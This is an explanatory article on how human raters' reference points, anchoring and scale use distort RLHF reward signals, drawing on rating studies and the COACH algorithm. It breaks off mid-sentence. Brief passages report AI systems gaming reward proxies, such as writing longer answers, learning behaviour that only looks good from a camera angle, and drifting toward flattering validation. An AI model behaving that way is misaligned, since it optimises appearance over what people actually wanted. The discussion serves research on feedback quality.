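# Reliable human feedback for AI when raters and designers judge by different reference points

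## How a human judgement becomes a training signal, and where reference points enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do next, to collect more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate household robot, so engineers ask people instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the method to 2011, when two groups independently proposed that an agent could learn from comparisons between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. The method became widely known much later, through ChatGPT.

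A rater is a person who scores, ranks or compares a system's outputs (also called a labeler, annotator or trainer in research papers). The designers set the rating task and decide what property the ratings should measure, such as helpfulness or difficulty. This property is called the construct. Every rater judges against some standard, called a reference point, whether or not they are aware of it. It may be the previous item on the screen, what the system managed yesterday, the rater's own skill, or a private understanding of the word "helpful". If the rater's reference point differs from the one the designers had in mind, training still runs without any visible error, but the system learns something other than what the designers intended.

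### From a judgement to a policy

For language models, the procedure has three steps, described in Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers begin with a model that can already answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a rater would judge an answer that no rater has seen. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In other settings, the steps often run in a loop. The generic algorithm in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues selects some of the agent's behaviour, collects a rater's judgement of it, refits the reward model, trains the agent for a while, and repeats.

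Developers use a reward model because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect. A rater could in principle type in a reward after every action, but training would have to wait for each one, and people find it hard to give such numbers consistently. People could instead demonstrate good behaviour, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that judging an answer is somewhat easier and cheaper than writing one. A comparison also shows which of two answers is better, which a single demonstration does not.

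The policy learns from the raters only through the reward model, which reduces their judgements to one number per answer. Training pushes the policy towards whatever raises that number. Length is a well-known example. Shah and colleagues describe reward models that favour longer answers over better ones. The raters may only have been rewarding informative answers, which tend to be longer, or tired raters may have used length as a rule of thumb. Either way, the policy can get more reward by writing more. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and designers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model they started with. This limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't improve the proxy itself.

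### Where people still do the judging

When a computer can check an answer, such as the result of a sum, developers now train on that check instead of on human judgement, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one component of post-training, the work that developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. He assigns RLHF and its close relatives mostly style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Sensible raters can most easily hold different standards on these matters.

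AI systems now do part of the judging too. A developer can give a language model written rules and have it assess the outputs. For very powerful future systems, Shah and colleagues expect human checking of every action to cost far too much, and they describe handing much of the work to cheaper AI judges. They still generally keep people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, and they discuss ways of dividing the items between human and AI raters. The question of reference points remains, because an AI judge that approximates human judgement will reproduce the standard behind that judgement, including any mismatch in it.

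Ordinary users also supply feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that commercial chat systems often restrict users to a thumbs up or down, or to a choice between two answers. Human feedback can also train models other than policies. *RENEW* (2026) applies human preferences to a world model, a learned simulation of how an environment responds to an agent's actions. The feedback is meant to make the simulation more accurate, and the agent's goals come from elsewhere.

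### The Bradley-Terry model

In a pairwise comparison the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one, without scoring either. To turn a pile of such choices into rewards, an engineer needs a preference model, a formula that links a rater's choices to what the rater values. The usual one dates from 1952 and carries the names of its authors, Bradley and Terry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, still teaches reward modelling with it. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of outputs A and B, then

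P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where exp is the exponential function. With equal rewards the probability is one half. If A is ahead by one unit, the rater picks A about 73% of the time; at two units the figure is 88%, and at three it is 95%. So the formula allows for plenty of inconsistency on close calls and very little on lopsided ones.

The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary rewards, which the formula converts into a predicted probability for each choice the raters made. The engineer then fits the model by adjusting its parameters to make the product of these probabilities as large as possible. Each choice pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down, and the push is stronger when the predicted probability of that choice was lower. A choice predicted at 12% has about seven times the effect of one predicted at 88%. When a rater cannot decide, *RENEW*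 labels the tie 0.5, halfway between the labels for the two outputs.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. Comparisons alone can therefore establish whether one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good. R depends only on the output, so the formula has no term for who the rater was, what they had seen a minute earlier, or how they understood the instructions.

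The formula does allow for noise. Kaufmann and colleagues derive it by assuming that a rater perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. A common extension multiplies the rewards by a rationality coefficient β. A rater with a very high β almost always picks the better option, and a rater with β = 0 chooses at random. In their 2017 work on learning from preferences, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer completely at random one time in ten.

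Random errors in raters' judgements make the reward model less accurate, but more data reduces their effect. A reference point that many raters share shifts their answers in the same direction every time, so more comparisons only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

### Scores, and what a rater regards as ordinary

Ratings on a numerical scale bring the reference point out into the open. Suppose a rater scores outputs from 0 to 100 by the rule

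s = 50 + a(q − r)

Here q is the output's quality in the designers' sense, r is the quality that the rater regards as ordinary, and a is the spread of the rater's scores, meaning how many points the score moves for each point of quality. An output of quality r gets 50. A rater with a high r has high severity, a steady tendency to score the same item lower than other raters do. Together r and a describe the rater's scale use, or how the rater maps judgements to numbers.

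Real raters don't follow this rule exactly. For instance, Metz and colleagues report that people tend to give more positive than negative ratings. But the rule still shows how two honest and consistent raters can together mislead a reward model. Suppose a = 1 for both raters, and two outputs, X and Y, have qualities of 60 and 70.

| Rater | Score for X (quality 60) | Score for Y (quality 70) |
|---|---|---|
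| Lenient (r = 40) | 70 | 80 |
| Strict (r = 70) | 40 | 50 |

Each rater would score Y ten points higher than X. But if the designers split the work to save money, giving X to the lenient rater and Y to the strict one, the pooled scores are 70 for X and 50 for Y. A reward model fitted to those scores learns to give X, the worse output, a higher reward than Y.

The pooled gap between Y and X equals the difference in quality (10) minus the difference between the raters' reference points (30), or −20. With equal spreads, pooled scores reverse the true order whenever the stricter rater gets the better output and the raters' reference points differ by more than the outputs' quality does. If both raters score both outputs, X averages 55 and Y averages 65, which restores the correct order.

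In a large dataset, the effect of differences in raters' strictness depends on who rates which items. If items are assigned at random, these differences partly balance out over thousands of similar items and behave much like noise. Systematic assignment is worse. For example, if experts rate all the hard questions and are also the strict raters, the reward model will learn their strictness as a property of hard questions, and collecting more data in the same way won't correct it.

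Raters who agree on what is ordinary can still put outputs in the wrong order if they spread their scores differently. Suppose two raters share r = 50, but one has a = 2 and the other has a = 0.5. The first gives X a score of 70 and the second gives Y a score of 60, so the worse output again scores higher. Statistical methods can estimate each rater's r and a and correct for them, provided the raters' work overlaps enough to distinguish a harsh rater from a weak batch of outputs.

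### Anchoring

A rater's standard can also change during a session. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic evidence that irrelevant numbers shift judgements. Subjects watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether some quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the quantity by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

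Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring. People start from an initial value, such as a number or example they saw beforehand, and usually adjust too little from it. They can also produce the initial value themselves. In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. A rater who forms an impression from the opening lines of a long answer may likewise adjust it too little after reading the rest.

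The analogy is limited because those subjects were estimating facts, whereas a rating of quality has no correct answer to check against. Shah and colleagues therefore write only that biases from the psychological literature "likely" affect raters' preferences too. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues mentions two sources of anchoring. Earlier items may influence later ratings, and raters who can see one another's choices, or the predictions of a system trained on those choices, may adjust their own answers to match. Researchers have run direct tests on ratings of chatbots and of speech.

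Anchoring pulls a judgement towards what came before, so a high number beforehand raises the next score. An excellent item beforehand might instead lower the next score, because it can raise the rater's idea of what is ordinary, and under the scoring rule a higher r means a lower score. With a = 1, output X gets 60 from a rater whose r is 50, but only 45 if an excellent item has just raised that r to 65. A designer who corrects for the wrong effect will make the ratings worse.

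### Four sources of mismatch, and what a comparison removes

A rater's standard can differ from the designers' standard for four reasons. The first is recent context, when a previous item or number shifts the judgement. The second is scale use, when raters agree about quality but express it in different numbers. The third is the behaviour or ability the rater judges against, which may be what an agent did earlier, what it seems capable of, or how well the rater could do the task. The fourth is a different reading of the construct, when the designers ask about one property and the rater answers about another. Metz and colleagues, who approach the subject from interface design, give an overlapping list in which feedback can depend on earlier feedback, the user's knowledge, the interface and the agent's current policy.

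Comparisons have a reputation for being more stable than scores, and the scoring rule shows where that stability comes from. When one rater judges both X and Y, the difference between the two scores is

a(q_Y − r) − a(q_X − r) = a(q_Y − q_X)

and r has dropped out. The lenient and the strict rater from the table now agree that Y is better. The spread a is still there, but as long as it is positive it cannot change which output wins. At most it affects how reliably the rater picks the winner, much as β does in the Bradley-Terry model. So a comparison removes severity completely, and it takes care of recent context too if that context has moved the standard equally for both outputs. The condition can fail. If the output that the rater reads first sets the standard for the one that follows, r is no longer the same on both sides, and designers would do well to vary the order.

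If the rater holds the two behaviours to different standards, those standards do not cancel out in the comparison. Suppose the rater expects a quality of 45 from the agent that produced X and 65 from the agent that produced Y. With two reference points, the difference becomes a(q_Y − q_X) − a(r_Y − r_X). X exceeds expectations by 15 points and Y by only 5, so the rater picks X, even though one person judged both outputs side by side. Whether this is an error depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted to reward improvement, the rater gave the right answer. If they feed the choice into a formula that treats it as a judgement of quality, the reward model learns that X is the better output.

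When a rater reads the construct differently from the designers, the rater's scores measure something other than q. Suppose the designers want factual accuracy, but the rater goes by how confident an answer sounds. The same subtraction still removes r, but what remains is a measurement of confidence. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues cites 2024 work by Hosking and co-authors in which people tended to favour assertiveness over factuality, since facts are hard to check without outside help. A rater who judges by confidence can be perfectly consistent and can agree with every colleague who reads the question the same way, so high agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are measuring what the designers wanted. The same survey mentions a 2017 control experiment in which raters watched an agent through a camera, and the agent learned a behaviour that looked good only from that camera's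 angle.

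## Chatbot and speech ratings: the effect of what the rater saw just before

Researchers have measured how recent context shifts ratings of chatbot replies, synthetic speech, product reviews and search results. The ratings moved towards what came before in some experiments and away from it in others.

### A chatbot reply labelled 100

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested anchoring on 77 crowdworkers. Each worker saw 50 short conversations from Reddit, each with three possible next replies from different chatbots that the researchers had trained. Workers scored the replies for readability (how easy the text is to understand) and coherence (how well it fits the conversation), using any number they liked, a method called magnitude estimation.

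Some workers also saw the original Reddit reply, marked 100 for both readability and coherence, while the others saw neither the reply nor the scores. The experiment also varied whether workers answered both questions on one screen or each on a separate screen. Each worker saw only one of the four combinations, and each group had between 18 and 22 workers.

Santhanam and Shaikh give the averages in a short version of the paper under the same title. With both questions on one screen, mean readability was 83.13 among workers who saw the anchor and 64.97 among those who didn't. Mean coherence was 62.74 and 52.89 respectively. The anchor therefore moved the mean about half of the way to 100 for readability and about a fifth of the way for coherence. Putting each question on its own screen slightly reduced the effect, and was the only change of method in the experiment that did. Slow workers showed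 the effect too. Among those who took longer than average with both questions on one screen, the means were 72.35 with the anchor and 39.65 without it, although these subgroups were small and the workers chose their own pace.

Workers who saw the anchor also tended to agree more with one another. Novikova and co-authors found in 2018 that ratings became more consistent when raters compared each output with a model answer scored at 100. Santhanam and colleagues suspect that the number itself may produce some of that consistency, because everyone's ratings move towards it. If so, the higher agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate.

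Part of the shift may have a more favourable explanation, which is that raters adopted the designers' reference point. On a scale without fixed ends, workers who see no anchor have to invent their own unit, so one worker's 65 may not mean the same as another's. Workers in the anchor groups knew what 100 stood for. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because nobody knows the correct score for these replies and the number always appeared with the human reply. A group that saw the human reply without the number would have helped.

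### The other voices in a listening test

Developers of synthetic speech often rely on the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings. Listeners hear recordings one at a time and rate each from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The other recordings in the test serve as a reference point, although listeners get no model answer beforehand. Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the recordings, which researchers call range-equalizing bias.

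Suppose a listener always used the whole scale, giving the worst recording in a test 1, the best 5, and the others scores in between that rise evenly with quality. In a test with qualities from 0 to 100, a recording of quality 70 would get 3.8 and one of quality 80 would get 4.2. If the organisers removed everything below 60, the same two recordings would get 2.0 and 3.0. Both scores would fall by more than a point, and the gap between them would grow from 0.4 to 1.0. In the scoring rule introduced earlier, the listener's idea of ordinary quality (r) and the spread of the scores (a) would both have gone up.

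Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured the extent of this bias in real listeners. They started from an existing test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 sources of speech together, mostly synthesis systems from over a decade of research, plus a few natural voices. They reran the test with new listeners on the half with the best original scores, then kept halving the set until only the top 11 sources remained. Each source was represented by the same 32 recordings throughout.

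| Systems in the test | Largest fall in any system's score | Rank correlation with the original test (top 11) | Statistically clear differences among the top 11 (of 55 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | – | – | 2 |
| 93 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 17 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 25 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 25 |

The system whose score fell by 1.28 points, on a scale that spans only four, came from a 2011 competition and ranked last in the smallest test. In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 systems, but listeners who heard only those systems gave many 1s. They still gave more high scores than low ones, so they evidently kept some general idea of what good speech sounds like. Scores at the top barely moved; the largest rise was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook reader.

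Some of the fall may have other causes. Cooper and Yamagishi selected systems by their original scores, so any that had scored high by chance would have dropped anyway. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of a whole point, though, because each original score averaged 304 ratings. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the 2011 system's original rank was unreliable, and the change of listeners may also have contributed.

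The narrow tests were better at telling good systems apart. Listeners who heard all 187 systems gave the best ones such similar scores, near the top of the scale, that only two of 55 pairs differed clearly. The rankings changed considerably as the tests narrowed, but the systems that swapped places hadn't been clearly separated in the original test. A designer choosing between two strong systems should therefore test them among other strong systems, and not compare the resulting scores with those from a broader test.

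Adding better systems has a similar effect to removing worse ones. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier study in which researchers retested three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems each lost a full point. They kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer statistically significant. Something similar may have happened to Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser that scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in 2022 results. Those tests used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but stronger competition in each new test would produce such a decline.

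Developers also train models to predict MOS, much as others train reward models. If they pool scores from tests with different ranges, a mediocre recording from an old test can have a higher label than a better recording from a recent one. Correcting for individual raters won't solve this. The method in *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) subtracts each rater's average deviation from the other raters, so it doesn't remove a shift that all the listeners in a test share.

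### Fixed reference recordings

In a listening test called MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), listeners judge several versions of the same material together. Without being told which is which, they also hear a high-quality reference, normally the undamaged original, and one or more deliberately poor versions, called anchors. The reference and anchors are meant to keep listeners' use of the rating scale consistent.

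If designers know the quality of two fixed recordings, they should be able to work out how a listener uses the scale from the scores for those recordings. For example, if the poor recording has quality 20 and gets a score of 10, and the good one has quality 100 and gets 90, each extra point of quality adds one point to the score. The designers can then convert the listener's other scores to quality by adding 10. This assumes that the listener's scores rise in a straight line with quality between the two fixed recordings.

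The evidence suggests that fixed anchor recordings often aren't enough to keep scores comparable between tests. Cooper and Yamagishi report an earlier experiment in which researchers kept the anchors constant and varied the other samples. Scores still changed depending on whether the test contained more good samples or more bad ones. A plausible explanation is that listeners like to use all parts of the scale about equally often. When most samples are good, they spread the good ones over a wide stretch of the scale, which lowers the score of a middling sample even though the ends of the scale haven't moved. Fixed recordings therefore keep the ends of the scale steadier than the middle, and designers who want to compare scores from two dates also need a similar mix of other samples in both tests.

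### The first labels of a long session

A listening test usually has a planned set of items, but raters who produce training data may work through an open-ended queue. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of work at Microsoft's search engine Bing, using more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 people who rated web pages on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect". Pages and search queries came in random order, so the first page of a session should not have affected later labels. Yet when a rater's first label was "bad", later labels in that session were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". After an initial "perfect", later "perfect" labels were 47% more common.

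Those percentages probably overstate the anchoring. Raters at Bing differed widely in severity, and a lenient rater will both start with "perfect" more often and use it more often afterwards. The decline in matches over time is better evidence of anchoring, because a rater's permanent leniency wouldn't produce it. The second label matched the first more often than the third did, and the match rate fell to chance level some time after the tenth label.

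Experiments on search results have found effects in opposite directions. Thomas and colleagues cite 2013 work by Scholer and co-authors, who controlled the quality of the first twenty documents in a session. Raters who started with good documents gave the next 28 lower labels than raters who started with poor ones, by about 0.3 on a four-point scale. In a 2015 study by Shokouhi and co-authors, by contrast, raters were more likely to label the second document "perfect" after a "perfect" first one.

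Thomas and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results: raters may guess the quality of the first document and then adjust for any differences they notice in the next. Labels would then stay close together when the differences are small or hard to see, and move apart when the differences are obvious. The length of exposure may also matter. A rater can use one label as a starting point for the next, while twenty good documents in a row can change what the rater considers ordinary. The speech tests fit this second pattern.

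In side-by-side judgements, raters' preferences also depend on which side each item appears. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained raters two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a white background and the other a neon green one that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced raters comparing ordinary pages, the page on the left had an advantage of about 2%. Showing each system equally often on both sides keeps this bias from favouring either one. To reduce anchoring, Thomas and colleagues recommend mixing different queries in a session so that neighbouring documents are clearly different, but they did not measure how much this helps.

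### Choosing the first items and their order

Toker, Sarne and Schler measured a correction in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (2024). In 17 experiments, 1,640 annotators read product reviews and scored how positive the writer was from 1 to 5. The researchers treated the average score from a separate group, who saw the reviews in random order, as the correct score for each review. Annotators who started with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who started with very negative ones gave higher scores. The researchers call this anchoring, although the scores moved away from the opening reviews.

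Their remedy was to put three extra reviews at the start and discard the scores for them. To choose the three, they trained a simple statistical model to predict from the opening reviews whether an annotator's later errors would be large or small. It was right 61% of the time, when guessing would achieve about 50%. From the model they derived a recipe:

- The first review should not be extreme in either direction.
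- The second should be very negative.
- The third should be close to neutral.
- Earlier annotators should have largely agreed about the second and third.

Annotators then scored 15 food reviews. Their average error was 0.58 points without warm-up reviews, 0.54 after three random ones and 0.47 after three chosen by the recipe. So about a third of the gain came from having any warm-up, and the rest from the choice of reviews. The error fell most over the first five reviews, from 0.61 to 0.46. The recipe also cut the error from 0.44 to 0.34 on a second set of food reviews, and from 0.21 to 0.16 on hotel reviews, which the model had not been trained on.

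Toker and colleagues describe the first improvement as 19%. Their figures leave out the unavoidable error that comes from annotators having to give whole numbers when the correct scores are fractions. Including this error, about 0.19 points for the food reviews, reduces the improvement to roughly 14%. The method discards three scores per annotator, however long the session is. Because the correct scores are averages over other annotators, the method brings people closer to the group, and it would not help if the whole group had misunderstood the task.

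Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) worried that a borderline applicant might get in after a run of weak ones. In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, they tried two other approaches, correcting decisions afterwards and changing the order of the items. They used 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to a US graduate programme, and ran an experiment in which 90 crowdworkers read product reviews and said whether they were interested in buying the products.

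To correct decisions afterwards, the researchers trained a classifier without information about the order of the decisions. They used a formula to estimate the chance that a reviewer was anchored from the number of decisions since the last acceptance, and with that probability they allowed the classifier to change the decision. Agreement with the correct answers rose by about 2% for admissions and 5% for products. For admissions, the "correct" answer was the committee's final decision, and the researchers had trained the classifier on those same decisions. Some of the admissions gain may therefore come from replacing a reviewer's opinion with a good prediction of the committee's decision, whether or not the reviewer was anchored.

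To change the order in advance, Echterhof and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a worker's state from earlier decisions and a second program to pick the next product. This raised agreement by 7% compared with random order. Alternating strong and weak products depending on the worker's last decision took very little engineering and raised agreement by 3%.

It is less clear that they corrected anchoring. They measured bias as the correlation between the number of decisions since the last acceptance and the current decision. It was −0.25 for admissions and −0.22 for products, which means that another rejection was more likely after a long run of rejections. Anchoring that helped a borderline applicant who followed a run of rejections would have the opposite effect. A strict reviewer or a weak batch of applicants would produce the same correlation even if no decision influenced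 the next. The product task was also flawed because the researchers checked workers' interest in a product against the star rating from the person who had reviewed it, and someone who dislikes crime novels can sensibly decline one with five stars.

### Reviewing suggestions from an AI system

Raters increasingly see an AI system's answer first. To save time, developers have a model propose labels and ask people to correct them, and the proposed label can become the rater's starting point. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI system, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggested figures by hand to control where the errors fell.

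The researchers varied three conditions independently. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to type in the correct figure when they rejected a suggestion, and others did not. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

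Neither the quality of the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. In the sentiment experiments, by contrast, three opening reviews were enough to shift later scores. The task may explain the difference, since these participants could check each figure against a table on the same screen, while a sentiment annotator has to work out what a score of 3 means.

Having to type in the correct figure made participants reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, but they did not test this.

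Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a favourable view of it accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Participants also caught 82% of the errors that looked like misspelt numbers, but only 31% of those they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to detect. Raters are thus most likely to accept a plausible but wrong suggestion when they would need to understand the designers' standard to reject it.

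The experiment shows what makes people more or less willing to overrule an AI system. Because it had no group that worked without suggestions, it can't measure how much the suggestions influenced their answers.

### The rater's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that hours of stressful work or repeated exposure to disturbing material may also change which answers raters prefer. They guess that strained raters favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that language models then learn to write this way to people in distress.

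They calculate how such an effect would pass through training. If a fraction f of comparisons comes from raters in a changed state, and that state raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the average probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a reply that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to an extra reward of about 0.12. In the standard analysis, training the policy then multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

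Adding more raters would not remove the shift, or one caused by any other reference point that many raters share. If raters share employers, schedules and material, their judgements may also be correlated, and the data then contain less information than the same number of independent raters would provide. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the shift harder to detect but does not make it bigger.

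These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they have no direct evidence that RLHF raters' state changed as they worked or affected any model. The reports of psychological strain they cite come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They derive five predictions, some of which outsiders could check by comparing how public models respond to distressed and neutral messages. The most direct prediction is that raters increasingly prefer replies that validate the user as they see more disturbing content, but testing it requires records that only the developers and their contractors hold.

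The Bing data come closest to testing the proposed bias. Thomas and colleagues found that raters working between 2 and 6 in the morning gave much lower scores than those working in the early afternoon. Scores varied by more than six points out of 100 over the day, even after accounting for different people working at different hours. But this is a change in how harshly raters score, and having a rater compare two answers removes it. The proposed bias would affect comparisons too, because it changes which answer the rater prefers. Nobody has yet measured this in preference data.

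## The virtual dog: the same action praised or punished depending on earlier behaviour

A person who trains an agent watches it attempt the same task many times, so its past performance is an obvious reference point. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge an agent against that past performance. All participants scored the same step by a virtual dog, but the dog's earlier behaviour differed between participants.

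### One step, three histories

Participants, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, trained the dog to walk across a grid to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green tiles. The researchers told them that earlier training had made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them what each kind of dog does. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog avoided them by the shortest route.

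After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider labeled with punishments (scolding, a mild electric shock) on one side and rewards (praise, treats) on the other. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero.

Each participant watched three runs from the same starting tile. In the first two runs the dog behaved as described, and in the third every dog's behaviour was alright. The researchers had programmed all the moves in advance, so the feedback had no effect on the dog. They compared the scores for the first step of the third run.

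| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The table reports Wilcoxon signed-rank tests of whether scores lie systematically on one side of zero. The three groups differed (Kruskal-Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise Mann-Whitney tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, the "bad" group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both), but the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ significantly.

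The evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence that people praised the improved dog. A two-sided test of the 9.8 would give a p-value of about 0.09, and because the median is so far above the mean, some participants must have punished the dog. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

Participants may have deliberately rewarded improvement, as animal trainers do. Or the detour may have looked better to them after two runs through the green tiles, as a speech recording sounds better among poor ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, the same action in the same place received a different score because of what the agent had done before.

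### Feedback as a fixed reward

The simplest way to use feedback is to treat it as points and have the agent maximise the total. This can go wrong even when the rater's standard never changes. If an agent gains 10 points for a step towards the goal and loses 4 for a step back, it can pace back and forth and gain 6 points per round trip, whereas reaching the goal would stop it gaining more. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which people failed to teach simple learners to follow a path across a nine-square grid, often because the learners had found such a cycle.

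TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, avoids these cycles. It learns to predict the feedback a rater would give to each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up feedback over future steps, so pacing back and forth brings no extra benefit. But TAMER assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. If a rater praises a detour in the first week and punishes it in the second, TAMER has no single correct prediction to learn.

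A rater can make a TAMER agent unlearn good behaviour by praising it. Suppose the agent predicts feedback of 8 for staying still and 5 for moving forward. It stays still, but the rater has come to expect this and gives it only 1 point of praise. If the agent moves its prediction halfway towards each new score, its prediction for staying still drops to 4.5. Moving forward now has the higher prediction, so the agent moves forward.

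MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

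Raters commonly give weaker praise for good behaviour once it is familiar, and several earlier studies found that they taper their feedback as training goes on. If they taper it because the agent has improved, their lower scores do not mean that the behaviour has become less valuable.

### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would achieve on average from the same situation. Its definition is

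A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation, or state, and a is the action (not the spread of a rater's scores, as in the earlier scoring rule). Q(s,a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from the start, so it equals the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. The reward comes from the task the rater has in mind, and the agent never sees it directly.

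Suppose an agent has three possible actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and that its choice here does not change how it behaves afterwards.

| What the agent usually does | V | Advantage of worst action (0) | Advantage of middle action (5) | Advantage of best action (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes each equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

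The middle action earns +5 when the agent usually does worse and −5 when it usually does better, although the action's value is 5 in both cases. This is the scoring rule from earlier, with V as the reference point.

The best action's advantage also shrinks as the agent takes it more often. If the agent chooses only between the worst and best actions, the advantage is 5 when it takes the best one 50% of the time, 1 at 90%, and 0 at 100%.

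At any moment, the advantage ranks the three actions correctly because the same V is subtracted from each. But the middle action at the start of training (+5) scores higher than the best action at the end (0). An engineer who pools scores from all of training and treats them as measurements of quality will therefore rank some actions wrongly. The same could happen with ratings of successive chatbot versions if raters grade each version against the one before.

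### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for feedback of this kind, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In a standard actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second program that estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person. The version for real-time use works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action according to the probabilities in its policy.
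2. The rater gives a positive or negative number, or does nothing, which counts as zero.
3. COACH applies the number to an action from a moment earlier, because people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react.
4. It also applies the number, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that one. The record of recent actions that makes this possible is called an eligibility trace.
5. Positive feedback makes those actions more likely in the future, and negative feedback makes them less likely.

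Without the delay and the trace, the update is

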